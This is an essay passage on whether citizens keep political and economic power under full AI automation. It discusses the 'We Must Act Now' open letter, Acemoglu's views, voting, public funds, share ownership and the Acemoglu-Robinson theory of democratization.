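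Waiting for problems to appear before responding is reasonable for most problems with AI, because many useful applications come from people trying things that no committee would have approved. It works less well for a loss of power. Societies can manage badly behaved people because police, courts and voters have the power to stop them. If AI weakened those checks, nobody might be able to fix the problem by the time it appeared.

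Acemoglu also asks a narrower question than Kulveit and colleagues do. He wants citizens to help choose AI's direction now, while governments and companies still need them.

### Four sentences and sixteen Nobel laureates

*We Must Act Now*, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab open letter described in the last chapter, has four sentences, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The last sentence calls on economists, policymakers and technology leaders to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer AI toward complementing humans and benefiting society.

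The letter doesn't mention power, democracy or who should own the machines. The word "institutions" could cover all three, but someone who wanted no change in any of them could still sign. The signers had very different interests and were unlikely to agree on who should give up money or control. The Decoder names Joseph Stiglitz, a longtime critic of inequality, and Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve. Le360's *Nobel laureates among 200 experts calling for urgent action* adds OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark.

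Some signers went further in their own comments. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for "collective, democratic choices" instead of leaving the outcome to market forces, according to ABC News. Brynjolfsson wanted "prosperity for the many, not just the few". A month earlier, Acemoglu had told Fortune (2026) that the debate should be about the "enormous increase" in corporate power and AI's effects on jobs and inequality.

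The letter's main goal, AI that complements people, would also protect their bargaining power, since employers and governments would still need them. But the letter includes no plan for what to do if that goal fails. Korinek, one of its organizers, admitted to Lichtenberg that it is "extraordinarily difficult to anticipate what will happen next".

### Votes and shares

People might keep their influence without working, because the right to vote doesn't depend on having a job. Most retired people, for example, do little paid work, yet governments in rich countries pay them large pensions and seldom dare to cut them. The political scientist Carles Boix is also fairly hopeful. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021), he expects that AI may increase inequality and social tension in advanced democracies, but that growth and governments' ability to respond may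 soften the effects.

Pensioners are weaker evidence than they seem, because they live among workers who expect to retire one day and whose taxes the government needs. A vote also matters only if the people who control the money and the weapons accept the result. In the economy of fields, 99 of the 100 voters would gain from a tax of 14.85 a day on the landowner. But the landowner could spend up to that amount, three times what the 99 earn together, every day to defeat it. The side that spends more doesn't always win, so the tax might still pass, but the landowner would have a large advantage.

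Votes have the most influence before full automation, while employers and governments still need people. Citizens could use that time to set up a public fund that owns part of the machines, much as Norway set up a fund with its oil money. A later government might try to take the fund away, but taking away an existing fund is usually harder than never creating one.

Owning machines could also protect people, since shares pay dividends and carry votes in company decisions. Kulveit and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who doubts that capital keeps its owners in power when growth is fast. English landowners were in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began, but they lost power to entrepreneurs. Suppose a family's land makes up 10% of a country's wealth and gains 1% a year in value, while total wealth grows 10% a year. After 30 years, the family's share is under 0.8%,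 even though its land has risen in value.

Shares in a broad mix of companies would hold up better, because they would include many of the businesses that grew. But most people own few shares. Even a broad portfolio's value depends on the government's willingness to enforce ownership rights. In a 2018 paper that Kulveit and colleagues cite, Korinek and Stiglitz consider a future in which people become too weak to preserve their property rights. Ownership could give people a good income after full automation, but they would still need political power to protect it.

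### Whose subject it is

Economists can also reply that power is a matter for political science. A model that tried to explain both wages and revolutions would probably fail at both. But political scientists can't work on this question alone, because whether a government needs its citizens depends on what machines can do and where tax revenue comes from.

Economists also already have tools for studying this question. In *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), Acemoglu and James Robinson modeled why elites give poor people the vote. When revolution threatens, elites can promise higher benefits, but the poor don't believe them because elites could break the promise once the danger had passed. Extending the vote makes the promise harder to break. The theory extends easily to full automation. If machines can put down any revolt, elites have no reason to make concessions.

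Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson won the 2024 Nobel Prize in economics for work on how institutions form and affect prosperity. Economics therefore already includes the study of power, and an economist who leaves it out of a model of full automation is choosing a narrower question.

### If machines never do everything

The question of who holds power would matter much less if people remained necessary. Acemoglu argued in July 2026 that AI will be able to fully replace less than 5% of work over the next ten years, in an essay that Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *诺贝尔奖得主：如果我们开发得当，AI 不会威胁我们的工作机会* (2026). His example is Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that was already 95% accurate in 1997. Consumers gained almost nothing from this technology for two decades because of a corporate takeover, poor marketing and compatibility problems.

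This is a good reason to expect delays, and if Acemoglu is right, there is time to act. He proposes taxing labor and capital at the same rate, subsidizing projects that show how AI can help workers, and taxing digital advertising to weaken monopolies. But a ten-year forecast can't show that people will always be needed, and power could shift long before machines do everything. Soldiers and police officers are a small part of the workforce in most countries, so a government could replace many of them with machines without taking the total above 5%. It would then have much less reason to worry about whether people obey.

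Even if some human work always remains essential, most people may have little power. In Korinek and Juelfs's on-switch economy, production would stop if everybody refused to press the switch, so people acting together could demand almost anything. But if even one person will press it for a small payment, the others have nothing to bargain with.
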